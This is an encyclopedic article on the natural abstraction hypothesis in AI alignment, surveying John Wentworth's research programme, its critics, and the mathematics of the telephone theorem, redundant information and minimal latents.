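# Natural abstractions: the research programme in AI alignment and its uses in training and evaluation

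## Why alignment researchers study shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that people, AI systems and other learning systems come to describe the world with largely the same high-level concepts, however differently they are built. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. The researcher John Wentworth started a research programme on the hypothesis around 2020. The mathematical work aims to define what a concept is and when two minds must share one. The experimental work tests whether trained neural networks contain the concepts that people use.

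Alignment researchers study shared concepts because people want things for their friends, their health and the trees on their street. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth remarked that he cares about windows and trees and not much about fluctuations of quantum fields. A tree is a concept in a person's model of the world rather than a basic ingredient of physics. A developer who wants an AI to protect trees therefore needs something inside the AI that corresponds to that concept, so that the goal can refer to it.

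### The basic terms

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what certain predictions need. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), an outside review of the programme, gives the example of a computer chip. An engineer can ignore nearly all the detail of how the chip's many electrons move, track the voltages at various points, and predict the computer's behaviour almost as well. One level up, the engineer can ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as an idealised logic circuit. Most ways of dropping detail are useless. For example, a record of every thousandth electron would also be much shorter than the full description, but the engineer could predict almost nothing from it.

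An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world. A beginner's ontology of chess includes pieces, squares and legal moves. A strong player's also includes pins and weak squares, so the two players see the same board differently.

The observables of a model are the parts of the world it makes predictions about. A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved quantity in the model that helps explain the observables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a die of unknown bias as its standard case, in which the rolls are the observables and the bias is the latent. Ordinary objects are latents too. When we look at a tree, our eyes receive light, and we infer the tree from that light.

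When a neural network processes a photograph, each of its internal units takes a numerical value, called its activation. The pattern of activations is the network's representation of the photograph. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from these activations. To check whether an image network's activations contain information about dogs, a researcher records them for a few thousand photographs, labels each photograph "dog" or "no dog", and trains a probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe also works on new photographs, the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it.

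Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. For a variable *X* whose values *x* have probabilities *p(x)*, it is *H(X)* = −Σ *p(x)* log₂ *p(x)*. A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits, and a die that always lands on six has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. If a friend looks at the fair die and reports only whether the number is even, three faces remain possible and the uncertainty falls from 2.58 bits to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The mutual information between the report and the roll is therefore one bit.

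In these terms, a good abstraction is small but has high mutual information with whatever one wants to predict. Wentworth's example on AXRP was the water bottle beside him. It contains roughly 10²⁴ particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a person who wants to pick it up needs little else.

### The pointers problem

Latents let us state the difficulty about trees more precisely. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) describes an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about level with a peaceful one. In a few other worlds, the pictures happen to include news footage of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may well conclude from these rankings that people want atrocities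 kept out of the news.

Wentworth argues that the correction that seems obvious here, having the AI serve the things people value and not their estimates of those things, is much harder to state than it looks. For example, someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. Since there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do.

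He analyses the problem for an idealised person, an agent with a probabilistic model of the world who picks the actions with the highest expected utility. The utility is a function of latents in the agent's own model, such as other people, trees and cars. The agent's observations do not determine the values of those latents, since a smile can hide misery and no amount of video shows the position of every atom in a tree. The agent's behaviour does not fully reveal the utility function, because a person may care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, and those choices then give no evidence of the caring. Some latents, such as ghosts, may match nothing in the world.

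Instead of showing pictures, the AI could describe its possible actions and let the person rank them. This could work if the person were a perfect reasoner with an accurate model and unlimited computing power. But real people cannot foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, and some actions may not fit into their ontology at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

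An AI that adopts the human's model of the world inherits the human's errors and predicts badly, but if it uses a better model of its own, the latents that the human's values depend on may not be defined in that model. The pointers problem is the question of which things in the world, or in another model of the world, correspond to the latents in a given model, and what it means for them to correspond. The name comes from how the latents feel to the person, like pointers to real objects.

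In 2020 Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, though he exempted AI that purely imitates people, which has other problems. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) makes explicit that the framing also assumes value learning, in which an AI works out what people value and then acts on it. A developer who wants only a narrow tool, with a person in charge of every decision, could leave much of the problem unsolved. But even a request as modest as "don't damage the trees" needs a pointer to trees.

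Wentworth saw a possible approach in concepts like "tree". Unlike "ghost", which may refer to nothing, "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that examining one tree gives it information about others. If such concepts depend on the world rather than on human peculiarities, an AI might form them on its own, and the pointers would then have something in the AI's model to refer to.

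### Why agreement needs an explanation

Nothing guarantees that an AI will share human concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the observation that two models can make identical testable predictions but have entirely different internal structures.

Two models can make identical predictions while using different concepts. Suppose one forecaster believes that a coin has a fixed bias, treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, and updates after each flip. A second forecaster has no concept of bias. She starts with an urn containing one "heads" ball and one "tails" ball, uses the share of heads balls as the chance of heads, and adds a matching ball after each flip. Her model contains only a running tally, with no constant underlying all the flips. After seven heads in ten flips, both forecasters put the chance of heads at 8/12. Their predictions also match exactly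 after any other sequence of flips, so no experiment with the coin can favour one model over the other.

Wentworth gave a more extreme example on AXRP. A system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt the results before output, and it would perform perfectly even though everything in between looked like noise. A system can therefore predict well without having anything a person would recognise as the concept of a tree.

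In practice there is a good deal of agreement anyway, and Wentworth and Lorell cite three kinds of evidence for it. Human language works at all, neural networks seem to contain many structures that people can interpret, and engineers can often merge separate networks or graft part of one onto another, which would be surprising if each network encoded information in its own way.

The argument from language is based on how few examples a child needs to learn a word. A million-bit image file can take 2 to the power of a million different forms, and a rule for "apple" must classify each one as an apple or not. A learner using brute force would need about as many labelled examples as there are possible images to find the right rule. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word. This argument is persuasive about people, but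 people share a basic brain structure and much of their upbringing. Chan and colleagues therefore count similarity among human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general, and the evidence from neural networks matters more for alignment.

The hypothesis attributes the agreement to the structure of the world. Chan and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse could never predict the effects of each hair's movement on the cat, because noise drowns them out within a short distance, but the cat's position and direction matter to the mouse and would matter to nearly any creature or machine acting in the same room. Because little information travels far, systems that need to predict similar things should end up with similar summaries. This intuition supports some overlap but does not settle how much to expect.

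### The programme and the people in it

Wentworth's interest in the subject began with bacteria. Biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information and deciding where to swim, but the models they write are systems of equations for molecules, and nobody had a method for deriving the goals from the equations. Financial markets puzzled him in a similar way. Theorems seemed to imply that a market nobody can exploit must behave like a single agent with a utility function, but even ideal markets do not, because the trades they will accept depend on how they reached their current state. Both cases left him looking for a principled way to derive high-level descriptions from low-level mechanisms.

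John Wentworth's early posts on abstraction date from around 2020. In April 2021 he announced a project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. He wanted a tool that could find the abstractions in any given system, so that researchers could compare what different networks learn with one another and with human concepts. The obstacle was the amount of computation required. A table showing directly how one part of a wooden chair depends on another grows exponentially with the number of patches of wood. A hundred patches with ten states each give 10¹⁰⁰ entries. He turned to theory in search of a more compact description, and most of the programme's output since then has been theoretical.

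Chan and colleagues took this up in a 2023 review, and checked their understanding with Wentworth in person. They separated the programme's claims and wrote out formal proofs for two of its theorems. They also pointed out that no major test had taken place nearly two years after the announcement, even though Wentworth called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim and had sounded optimistic about experiments three times in 2021. Their criticism was fair, and much of the evidence from trained networks has come from machine-learning researchers with other purposes.

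Wentworth and David Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on "natural latents", a mathematical condition under which one agent's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another's. They wrote a first paper for a conference, but every result in it carried an awkward caveat. A cleaner version, *Natural Latents*, appeared in September 2025, and in the accompanying forum post they called the first paper mediocre because of that caveat.

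By the end of that year their attention had moved on. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) calls natural latents a major foothold, but says the mathematics explains a lot about which information must pass between parts of a system and much less about how a mind encodes that information, or about the laws that connect high-level quantities, such as the gas laws. He describes the search for the next step as wide open. A successor paper from 2026 is hard to find. Outsiders still engage with the existing work. In *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a newcomer to natural latents complains of big gaps in the literature and too much hand-waving between the mathematics and its examples.

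Very few people do this work. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of alignment research, names Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, and estimates the total effort at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. The entry also lists academic papers, one with about thirty authors, on how similar the representations of different networks and brains are. That related field is much larger and does not depend on Wentworth's mathematics.

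### Four reasons for the work

Wentworth's plan for alignment is to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, find a good goal among them, and redirect the AI's planning towards it. He concentrates on abstraction because he believes that most otherwise workable plans get stuck there. Chan and colleagues list four reasons for the research and find some more convincing than others.

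The most immediate reason is strategic. If AI systems form human concepts by default, a large part of alignment consists of pointing a system at the right one. If human values are among the shared concepts, which would be especially lucky, even crude methods might succeed. If AI systems do not form human concepts, developers may need to put effort into making them do so. Either answer would change what researchers ought to work on, so the question is worth settling. The reviewers agree, though they doubt that Wentworth's kind of theory is the quickest way to settle it.

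Researchers also study abstractions to understand the foundations of agency. Theorists often describe an agent by its utility function, but the inputs to a human's utility function are things like apples and music, not quantum wavefunctions. Even the line between an agent and its surroundings is an abstraction, since physics contains no such boundary. The reviewers find it plausible that a theory of agency rests on abstraction, but they note that people can do a great deal of useful probability without measure theory, its formal foundation. Researchers might likewise be able to study agency without first having a theory of abstraction.

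A theory of abstraction might also produce better definitions. Alignment researchers argue about "agency", "search" and "modularity" without agreeing on what these terms mean. Wentworth's example of how to fix this is Claude Shannon, who he says took ten years to turn a handful of vague ideas about information into exact ones. Wentworth wants a method that doesn't require someone of Shannon's ability. With a test for what counts as a good concept, researchers could check a proposed definition much as they check a proof. Chan and colleagues think this is unlikely to succeed but worth trying. One difficulty they raise is that "modularity" looks like a mathematical abstraction, while the existing theory deals with physical ones like trees.

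The last reason is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Wentworth holds that the main task is to match structures in the network to structures in the world, such as showing that a certain neuron responds only to trees. He thinks researchers cannot do this well without knowing what kinds of structure the world contains. The reviewers accept the goal but reject his low opinion of current methods. They point out that researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so they can test a guess about what an internal activation means by tracing how the network transforms those inputs.

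## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The physical world might allow short, useful summaries that people don't use, or people might use them while AI systems use different ones. A developer who wants an AI to protect trees would face a different problem in each case.

### Wentworth's three claims

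When Wentworth announced his project in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divided the hypothesis into abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away. For example, suppose balls are bouncing around a box without losing energy, and an observer knows their positions and speeds almost exactly. Each collision magnifies her small error, and she soon can't say where any ball is. She still knows the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, because these don't change, but her later predictions can use little else. Wentworth also mentions a sled on a slope. Billions of things, including the phase of the moon, could conceivably affect its speed, but experimenters who control about a dozen of them get a consistent speed.

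Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learning systems arrive at roughly the same summaries. Wentworth told a reader that convergence concerns the structures inside a system, so making the same predictions, as the two coin forecasters do, is not enough.

Wentworth proposed a kind of experiment for each claim. For abstractability, researchers would simulate something realistic in fine detail and measure how much information about one part reaches distant parts. If a summary of that information repeatedly had to be nearly as large as the part itself across different simulations, that would be evidence against the claim. For human-compatibility, they would check whether the summaries contain things people recognise. A simulated room whose summary had no variables for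 the chairs would count against it. For convergence, they would train a predictor in a simulated world whose abstractions they already knew, then look for those abstractions inside the predictor. If it did well without them, that would be evidence against convergence. Wentworth considered this last claim partly mathematical. He hoped for theorems about which systems learn which abstractions, but in 2021 he was not sure what the theorems should say.

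### A finer list

Chan, Lang and Jenner treat abstractability as background because hardly anyone disputes that some version of it is true. They mainly distinguish universality, the claim that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions, from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions as information that many parts of a system carry. A person can accept universality and reject the description, just as someone can believe that heavy objects attract each other and think Newton's theory is wrong. The reviewers then divide universality into four smaller claims.

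The least demanding version of the hypothesis is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same small set of abstractions. Different systems may track different properties of a rotating gear, such as its angle, speed, mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom inside it. Two systems with no concepts in common would not refute this claim, because they could have learned different subsets. Stronger evidence against it would be a series of successful systems that each tracked different microscopic details, so that the set of abstractions grew with every system researchers examined.

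The reviewers also attribute to Wentworth the claim that the stock of abstractions is roughly discrete. Suppose one system tracks a gear's rotational speed ω and its temperature *T*, while another tracks only the product ω^α · *T*^β for some fixed exponents α and β. If both exponents are 1, a gear turning at 10 radians per second at 300 kelvin and one turning at 5 radians per second at 600 kelvin both give 3,000, so the second system cannot distinguish them. Changing the exponents slightly gives another quantity that keeps slightly different information, so the possible mixtures form a continuum. If the stock is discrete, real systems use speed, temperature or both, rather than these mixtures.

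This seems plausible for gears, since the motion of the next gear depends on the speed, and the state of the grease depends largely on the temperature. A system that stored only the product would predict both badly. But it could store two mixtures, such as ω*T* and ω/*T*. Multiplying them gives ω², and dividing the first by the second gives *T*², so the pair contains the same information as speed and temperature. Measuring information therefore cannot show which pair is natural. The claim has to be about the quantities a system computes with, and Chan and colleagues complain that the programme's theorems, which are all about information, don't establish claims of this kind.

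The natural abstraction hypothesis allows for slightly different versions of a concept to suit different goals and environments. It claims only that these versions are similar enough for separate concepts to remain distinct. The claim would be false if researchers looked inside many capable networks and found variables spread across the whole range of possible mixtures of concepts.

The reviewers' third claim is that general-purpose systems can in principle learn all natural abstractions. Without this claim, an AI could use only natural abstractions and still permanently share none with people. Someone who has never seen snow, for example, will probably have no concept of it, but after a few encounters she will recognise it as a distinct kind of thing. If the claim is true, people could likewise learn an unfamiliar concept from an AI once they encountered the thing it describes. Wentworth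 and the reviewers both make an exception for much larger systems, which might use abstractions too detailed for a human brain to hold.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, contains a good test of this claim. A person from North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have almost no contact with outsiders, lacks the concept of a laptop, but this would not count as evidence against the hypothesis. If he moved to a city, worked as a programmer, used a laptop ten hours a day and still lacked the concept, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, or at least that "laptop" is not a natural abstraction.

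Finally, people and machine-learning models must both be among the systems that use natural abstractions. Wentworth wrote more about people than about models, but using the hypothesis in alignment depends on both. A network that predicted the world as well as a person does but contained nothing corresponding to trees would count against this claim. Failing to find the concept in a network would be weaker evidence, because researchers might have looked for it in the wrong form.

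### Cases that strain the mathematical description

Numbers are hard to fit into Wentworth's account. A reader of the review described a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor of a room. Examining any small patch of a gear reveals how fast the whole gear is turning, but examining the sweater doesn't reveal that there are three objects. Yet "three" seems as natural as any concept. One commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* even offered the counting numbers as obvious proof that natural abstractions exist.

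*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), another LessWrong post, explains that arithmetic is useful because it reduces what a learner has to remember. A learner who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 needs no separate facts about apples, sheep and photons. This explanation applies to nearly any learner with limited memory and doesn't require one object to carry information about the number. The number three is therefore a problem for the mathematical description but not for universality. Chan and colleagues suggest that some mathematical abstractions, such as the Fibonacci sequence, recur often enough in nature that they may also become physical abstractions, which the theory does cover.

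A different problem is that if a concept contains only information that is relevant far away, an AI's concept of a diamond might include hardness, shine and density but leave out the arrangement of the carbon atoms. An AI with the goal of making diamonds could then fill the world with a material that is easier to make and looks and behaves the same from the outside.

Wentworth replied with the example of a tree species' DNA. The sequence is mostly invisible from outside, and biologists had a concept of it well before they could read it in full. But trees far apart have roughly the same sequence because they inherited it from common ancestors. "Far away" therefore includes the insides of other trees, and the same tree at a later time. The same reasoning applies to diamonds, because the pattern of carbon atoms repeats throughout each stone and from one stone to the next.

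### Which systems count

A commenter on the review could not tell which systems the phrase "most cognitive systems" covered, or how anyone would know that most of them had some property. Whenever two systems failed to share a concept they ought to share, a defender could answer that the hypothesis was only about most systems. The commenter wanted people to say so if they meant only animal brains and artificial neural networks.

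Wentworth has only roughly defined which systems the hypothesis covers. In 2021 he was unsure of the exact class, but thought it involved limited computation and evolution, in a sense broad enough to include training neural networks. By the time of the 2023 review, his candidate was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". Neither description is precise enough for a researcher to list the systems and count how many converge.

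*Abstractions are not Natural* describes the same difficulty in conversation. People would readily agree that many systems don't share abstractions, then move on to some other part of the hypothesis without treating this as evidence against it. Wentworth's reply to the post is more definite than his attempts to describe the class. He wrote that a failure to converge among systems with different goals, constraints and selection pressures is among the most standard things that would falsify the hypothesis. This applies only if the systems interact with mostly the same environment, their goals and training reward fairly general abilities, and they actually acquire those abilities.

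This makes the hypothesis testable, but the test depends heavily on how researchers measure general ability. Wentworth also holds that full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. A researcher who measured generality by checking for those abstractions would exclude every counterexample in advance. Researchers therefore need an independent measure, such as performance on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, and should choose it before looking inside the systems.

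### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* attributes shared concepts almost entirely to similarities between the systems that share them. It argues this by comparing pairs of systems that differ in one respect and end up with different abstractions. For example, if two otherwise identical machines watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera, only the first forms a concept of blue. Similarly, a tarantula cannot form the concept of Bulgaria, even with unlimited exposure to lectures on Bulgarian history.

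The most precise example is a game on a 6-by-6 grid of squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. The score is the number of black squares in the top half plus the number of white squares in the bottom half. One program that plays perfectly has a separate instruction for every square in each colour, 72 in all. A training process that penalised long programs would favour one with four instructions, which groups the squares into "top half" and "bottom half" and ignores their exact positions. The shorter program uses an abstraction that the longer one lacks, although both play equally well.

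The author then changes only the goal. A second player, also under pressure to keep its program short, gets points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner 4-by-4 square. It would presumably learn "rim" and "middle" and have no use for "top half".

A defender could exclude each of these cases by requiring that the systems have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. But the author writes that with enough such requirements, the hypothesis comes close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", under which systems identical in every respect share their abstractions.

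Wentworth accepts only the requirement of a similar environment. He replies that different senses make convergence harder, but capable systems can compensate for them. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet they formed useful concepts of both as their abilities grew. Another commenter cites deafblind people, who can learn to follow speech by feeling a speaker's face, and Helen Keller, who learned to speak without hearing. These cases show that a person can acquire a concept through an unusual sense, but they are weaker evidence about discovering one independently, since Keller had a human brain and teachers who already had the concepts.

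Wentworth argues that systems with different goals and constraints must use natural abstractions to reason both correctly and efficiently. Reasoning about every low-level detail instead gives correct answers, but may take exponentially more computation or data. A system that uses an abstraction that doesn't fit the world predicts badly. A given system may use only some of the natural abstractions, so narrow systems may have quite different concepts. The hypothesis still predicts that they draw these concepts from the same discrete set.

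The 72-instruction program shows what he means. It is correct, and it is practical for 36 squares. On a grid a million squares wide and a million high, it would need two trillion instructions, while the program with two halves would still need four. A commenter on *An Ontology of Representations: Limits of Universality* (2026), an essay critical of the hypothesis, reports a similar effect in real training. When trained on a small body of text, the commenter's network memorised particular associations and reached 97% accuracy in training, but what it learned did not transfer to new material. The same architecture reached only 42.75% on a body of text too large to memorise, but it formed concepts that also applied to novels it had never seen. These figures come from one person's forum comment, so they illustrate the point more than they establish it.

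The pixel game with two goals is harder to dismiss, because both players are efficient. Another commenter suggests putting them on the same board. The two players want opposite colours on half of the squares, so each must predict what the other will do, and the first player then has good reason to learn "rim" and "middle". One player's goal becomes part of the environment that others dealing with that player have to understand. This may be why people learned to read the dances that honeybees use to direct each other to flowers, though people have no need of nectar. The post had already objected that this took researchers years of deliberate study, which is hardly what "naturally converge" suggests.

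Both sides can agree that some concepts depend on the observer. Nobody expects aliens to use the metre, and other human cultures measured in cubits and stadia, though all these cultures had a concept of distance. The two sides disagree about how much of a capable system's ontology is like distance and how much is like the metre. Alex Altair, whose conversation with the author prompted the post, suggested a way to measure this. Small changes in a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, while large changes in its abstractions would require exponentially different goals. The author found this promising but knew of no work on it. It would also help to prove that agents cannot achieve their goals without a certain set of abstractions. For now, Wentworth's argument about cost is a plausible conjecture.

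### The argument from thermodynamics

*An Ontology of Representations* disputes the hypothesis using Wentworth's favourite example, a gas. Wentworth claims that the energy, particle count and volume of a gas summarise everything useful for predicting its motion after a short time, whether the observer is a person, an alien or a superintelligence. The essay objects that such summaries depend partly on choices physicists make, and that other observers could choose differently.

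The clearest case is thermodynamic entropy, which depends on how many microscopic arrangements of the molecules are compatible with the gas's large-scale state. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, physicists divide the range of possibilities into cells and count the cells, which is called coarse-graining. Classical mechanics does not determine the size of the cells, so it does not determine the entropy. The entropy of the exact probability distribution over arrangements stays constant over time, and the familiar increase appears only after coarse-graining. Temperature has a related problem. In an ordinary gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a gas of photons also has a temperature and contains no molecules.

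The point about cell size is weaker than it looks, because halving every cell doubles the count for every state, which adds the same constant to every entropy and leaves the differences between states unchanged. The variables that Wentworth names (energy, particle count and volume) also require no cells. The essay's point about the choice of large-scale variables is stronger, since different choices do produce different descriptions, but some choices work much better than others. A physicist who commented on Chan and colleagues' review pointed out that most sets of variables can't be used to predict even their own future values, because those depend on details outside the set. The variables of fluid dynamics are an exception, and the remaining microscopic detail is close to random. Anyone who wants to predict a fluid's behaviour therefore has reason to prefer these variables, whatever instruments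 they have.

Scale is a more serious difficulty. The essay describes physics as a patchwork of theories for different scales, whose concepts often don't carry over smoothly from one scale to the next. An AI trained only on cosmological data might organise its ontology around the distribution of dark matter and have no concept of a chair. The hypothesis allows for this, because different systems may learn different subsets of the natural abstractions. The hypothesis would be in doubt if a capable AI of this kind then spent a long time among chairs, had good reason to predict them, and still could not learn the concept. The essay gives reasons to think that concepts from different scales may not combine neatly, but it doesn't show that a single system cannot learn both. It also explains the agreement among current models by the fact that they all train on human photographs and text, but that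 explanation needs evidence from the models themselves.

### Natural kinds and convergent evolution

Philosophers have long debated whether there are natural kinds, categories that correspond to real structure in the world rather than just human conventions. Chan and colleagues place the hypothesis near the view that there are, but note that a car can be a natural abstraction just as a tree can, whereas philosophers dispute whether artefacts form natural kinds. *An Ontology of Representations* compares the hypothesis to convergent realism, the position that scientific theories get closer to the truth about a mind-independent world as science develops. The hypothesis also goes further, because it makes a prediction about learners. Even if realism were true, Wentworth would still have to show that learners with limited resources do best by using the world's real categories. *Abstractions are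 not Natural* observes that general relativity may be the objectively correct way to think about gravity, but plenty of intelligent agents will never use it.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker alternative by analogy with biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast and efficiently. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no spine and look nothing like sharks. The post suggests that concepts likewise converge among learners with similar environments and pressures, and that this convergence may depend on an easily overlooked feature of the learner.

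Its main example is image recognition. Standard classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but adding a faint pattern of noise can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, and the changes needed to fool them became much easier for people to understand. For example, to turn a cloud into a mountain, the changes now had to include a dark outline and use the white of the cloud as snow. The match with human concepts improved a great deal when the researchers changed how the network took in images, even though the images still came from the internet.

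A defender of natural abstractions replied in the comments that the relevant pressures are close to universal, because every learner needs to predict well and to save time and memory. The defender conceded that if systems had to share much more than that, the hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it interesting. The image classifiers are a difficult case for this reply, because the ordinary ones were also under pressure to predict well. Wentworth's condition about general ability could exclude them, since a network that only labels photographs is a narrow system.

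## Information at a distance and redundant information

Researchers can't settle such cases without an exact definition of an abstraction, and Wentworth has tried several. The slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* give his earliest, which defines an abstraction of an object as a summary that keeps whatever information about the object is relevant to things "far away" from it.

### The telephone theorem

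In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and small mistakes add up until the last player hears something unrecognisable. The last player may still be able to guess the message's length, because each player passes that on fairly reliably. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth used the game to model how information travels through the physical world. Someone who estimates a toaster's temperature from the air across the kitchen depends on many layers of air in between, each of which directly affects only the next.

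Let *M₀* be the state of the toaster and *M₁*, *M₂* and so on the states of successive layers. These states form a Markov chain, so each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. By the telephone theorem, the mutual information *I(M₀; Mₙ)* between the toaster and layer *n* approaches a limit as *n* grows, and layers far from the toaster pass on nearly all of their remaining information about it.

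The proof begins with the data processing inequality, by which processing a message cannot add information about its source. *I(M₀; Mₙ)* therefore never rises from one layer to the next. It also can't fall below zero, so if it is finite at the start, it must approach a limit. The loss at each step therefore becomes arbitrarily small far enough along the chain.

The loss in one step equals *I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)*, the information that layer *n* adds about the start once layer *n* + 1 is known. When this loss is close to zero, the two layers give nearly the same probabilities for the start, so *P(M₀ | Mₙ)* ≈ *P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)*. These conditional probabilities are what the chain transmits over long distances.

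For example, suppose the state consists of two bits, each set by a fair coin flip. At each step, the first bit stays the same and the second flips with probability 0.1. After *n* steps, the second bit differs from its starting value with probability *pₙ* = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2. The state then shares 2 − *H(pₙ)* bits of information with the starting state, where *H(p)* is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*.

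| Steps | Chance that the second bit is wrong | Bits shared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.01 |

After one step, an observer who sees the second bit can be 90% sure of its original value, but after ten steps only 55% sure. In the limit, only the bit that the chain copies perfectly remains.

The first bit always has the same value in neighbouring layers. Wentworth calls this kind of equality a deterministic constraint. In his gas example, the layers are snapshots of the molecules at successive times, and the conserved quantities provide the constraints.

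The constraint may hold only in the limit, as Wentworth illustrates with pieces of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match an old one, throws the old one away, and then does the same with each new piece. Each cut has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. After many generations, no single string is a reliable guide to the original length, but the average of a whole generation is much more stable. The eleventh generation has 2,048 strings, and its average typically differs from the previous one by only about 0.02 millimetres. However many generations follow, the standard deviation of the average's total error stays below 1 millimetre. Some information about the original length therefore survives, although successive averages are unlikely to be exactly equal. Chan and colleagues warn that readers of short summaries of the theorem tend to miss this point.

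A commenter on the post found the mathematics rather tautological, because the best summary of a layer for predicting the start is the prediction itself, and a quantity that cannot rise or go below zero must eventually level off. The commenter also pointed out that the theorem differs from the original definition. Wentworth wanted to summarise a nearby object to predict many distant things, but the theorem fixes one thing to predict and summarises layers increasingly far from it.

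The theorem also does not imply that the summary is small. If both bits were passed on perfectly, the theorem would still hold, and the summary would be the entire state. Nor does it imply that the surviving probabilities correspond to a familiar quantity like temperature.

### Redundancy and resampling

Dividing the same system into different layers can give a different telephone summary. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth looked for a definition that doesn't depend on the choice of layers. He started from the observation that we can learn a good abstraction from many places, just as we can learn a gear's speed from any small patch of the gear.

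He made this precise with a procedure called resampling. Suppose we have the genomes of many people. We replace one with a random draw, using the probabilities implied by the others. Where all the others are the same, the replacement will match them. Where 10% of them have a mutation, the replacement has about a 10% chance of having it. We then do the same with another genome, and continue for a very long time. The redundant information is whatever we can still learn about the original collection from the final one.

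The system is a set of variables *X₁*, …, *X_N* with a known joint probability distribution. If *X⁰* is the starting state and *X^∞* is the state after indefinitely many redraws, the amount of redundant information is the mutual information *I(X⁰; X^∞)*. Statisticians call this redrawing procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions.

The simplest case is a coin flip and a written record of the result. If the record is always right, redrawing either one given the other restores the original result, so the one bit is never lost. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw can add an error, much as each step did for the second bit in the chain. After eleven redraws, less than a hundredth of a bit of information about the original result remains.

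In a finite system with noise of this kind, resampling eventually destroys all information about the initial state. Wentworth therefore considers infinitely large systems, where the information that survives can depend on how he takes the limits. Suppose a million people measure a stick, each with an error of about 1 millimetre. If we repeatedly redraw the stick's length given the measurements, and then the measurements given the length, the average measurement drifts by roughly a hundredth of a millimetre in a hundred rounds and roughly a centimetre in a hundred million. The length is thus redundant if the number of measurements grows much faster than the number of rounds, but not if the number of rounds grows much faster. Wentworth left this problem for a mathematician to resolve.

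Chan and colleagues also point out that if a system consists of two copies of every variable, redrawing one variable at a time preserves all the information in it, including details that nobody would call abstract. To keep only highly redundant information, we would have to redraw several variables together, and there is no principled rule for how many.

The definition has an important advantage over the telephone theorem. Suppose a chain of separate layers transmits some information indefinitely, so that an observer could read it from any distant layer. Redrawing a variable in one layer leaves the information intact in the others, so it survives resampling. If this argument holds, redundant information contains the telephone summary for every possible choice of layers.

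Wentworth wrote that, if the proofs held up, abstractability was "now basically proven", but admitted in the same passage that he had not yet dealt with the size of the summary. The reviewers objected that the claim was entirely about the summary being small. Wentworth replied that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from physics that deterministic constraints are low-dimensional in practice, meaning that a few numbers are enough to describe them, and he now thought this might not be true in general.

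### Minimal latents

At the end of 2022 Wentworth tried a third definition, which started from the mind that forms the concept. An agent sees many trees and explains them with a latent, its general concept of a tree. Given this latent, the agent should learn nothing more about the other trees from looking at one of them. This condition later became half of the definition of a natural latent.

Many latents satisfy this condition, including useless ones such as a list of every fact about every tree. Wentworth therefore asked for the minimal latent, *Λ\**. It makes the variables independent, and any other latent *Λ* that does so contains all of *Λ\**'s information about them.

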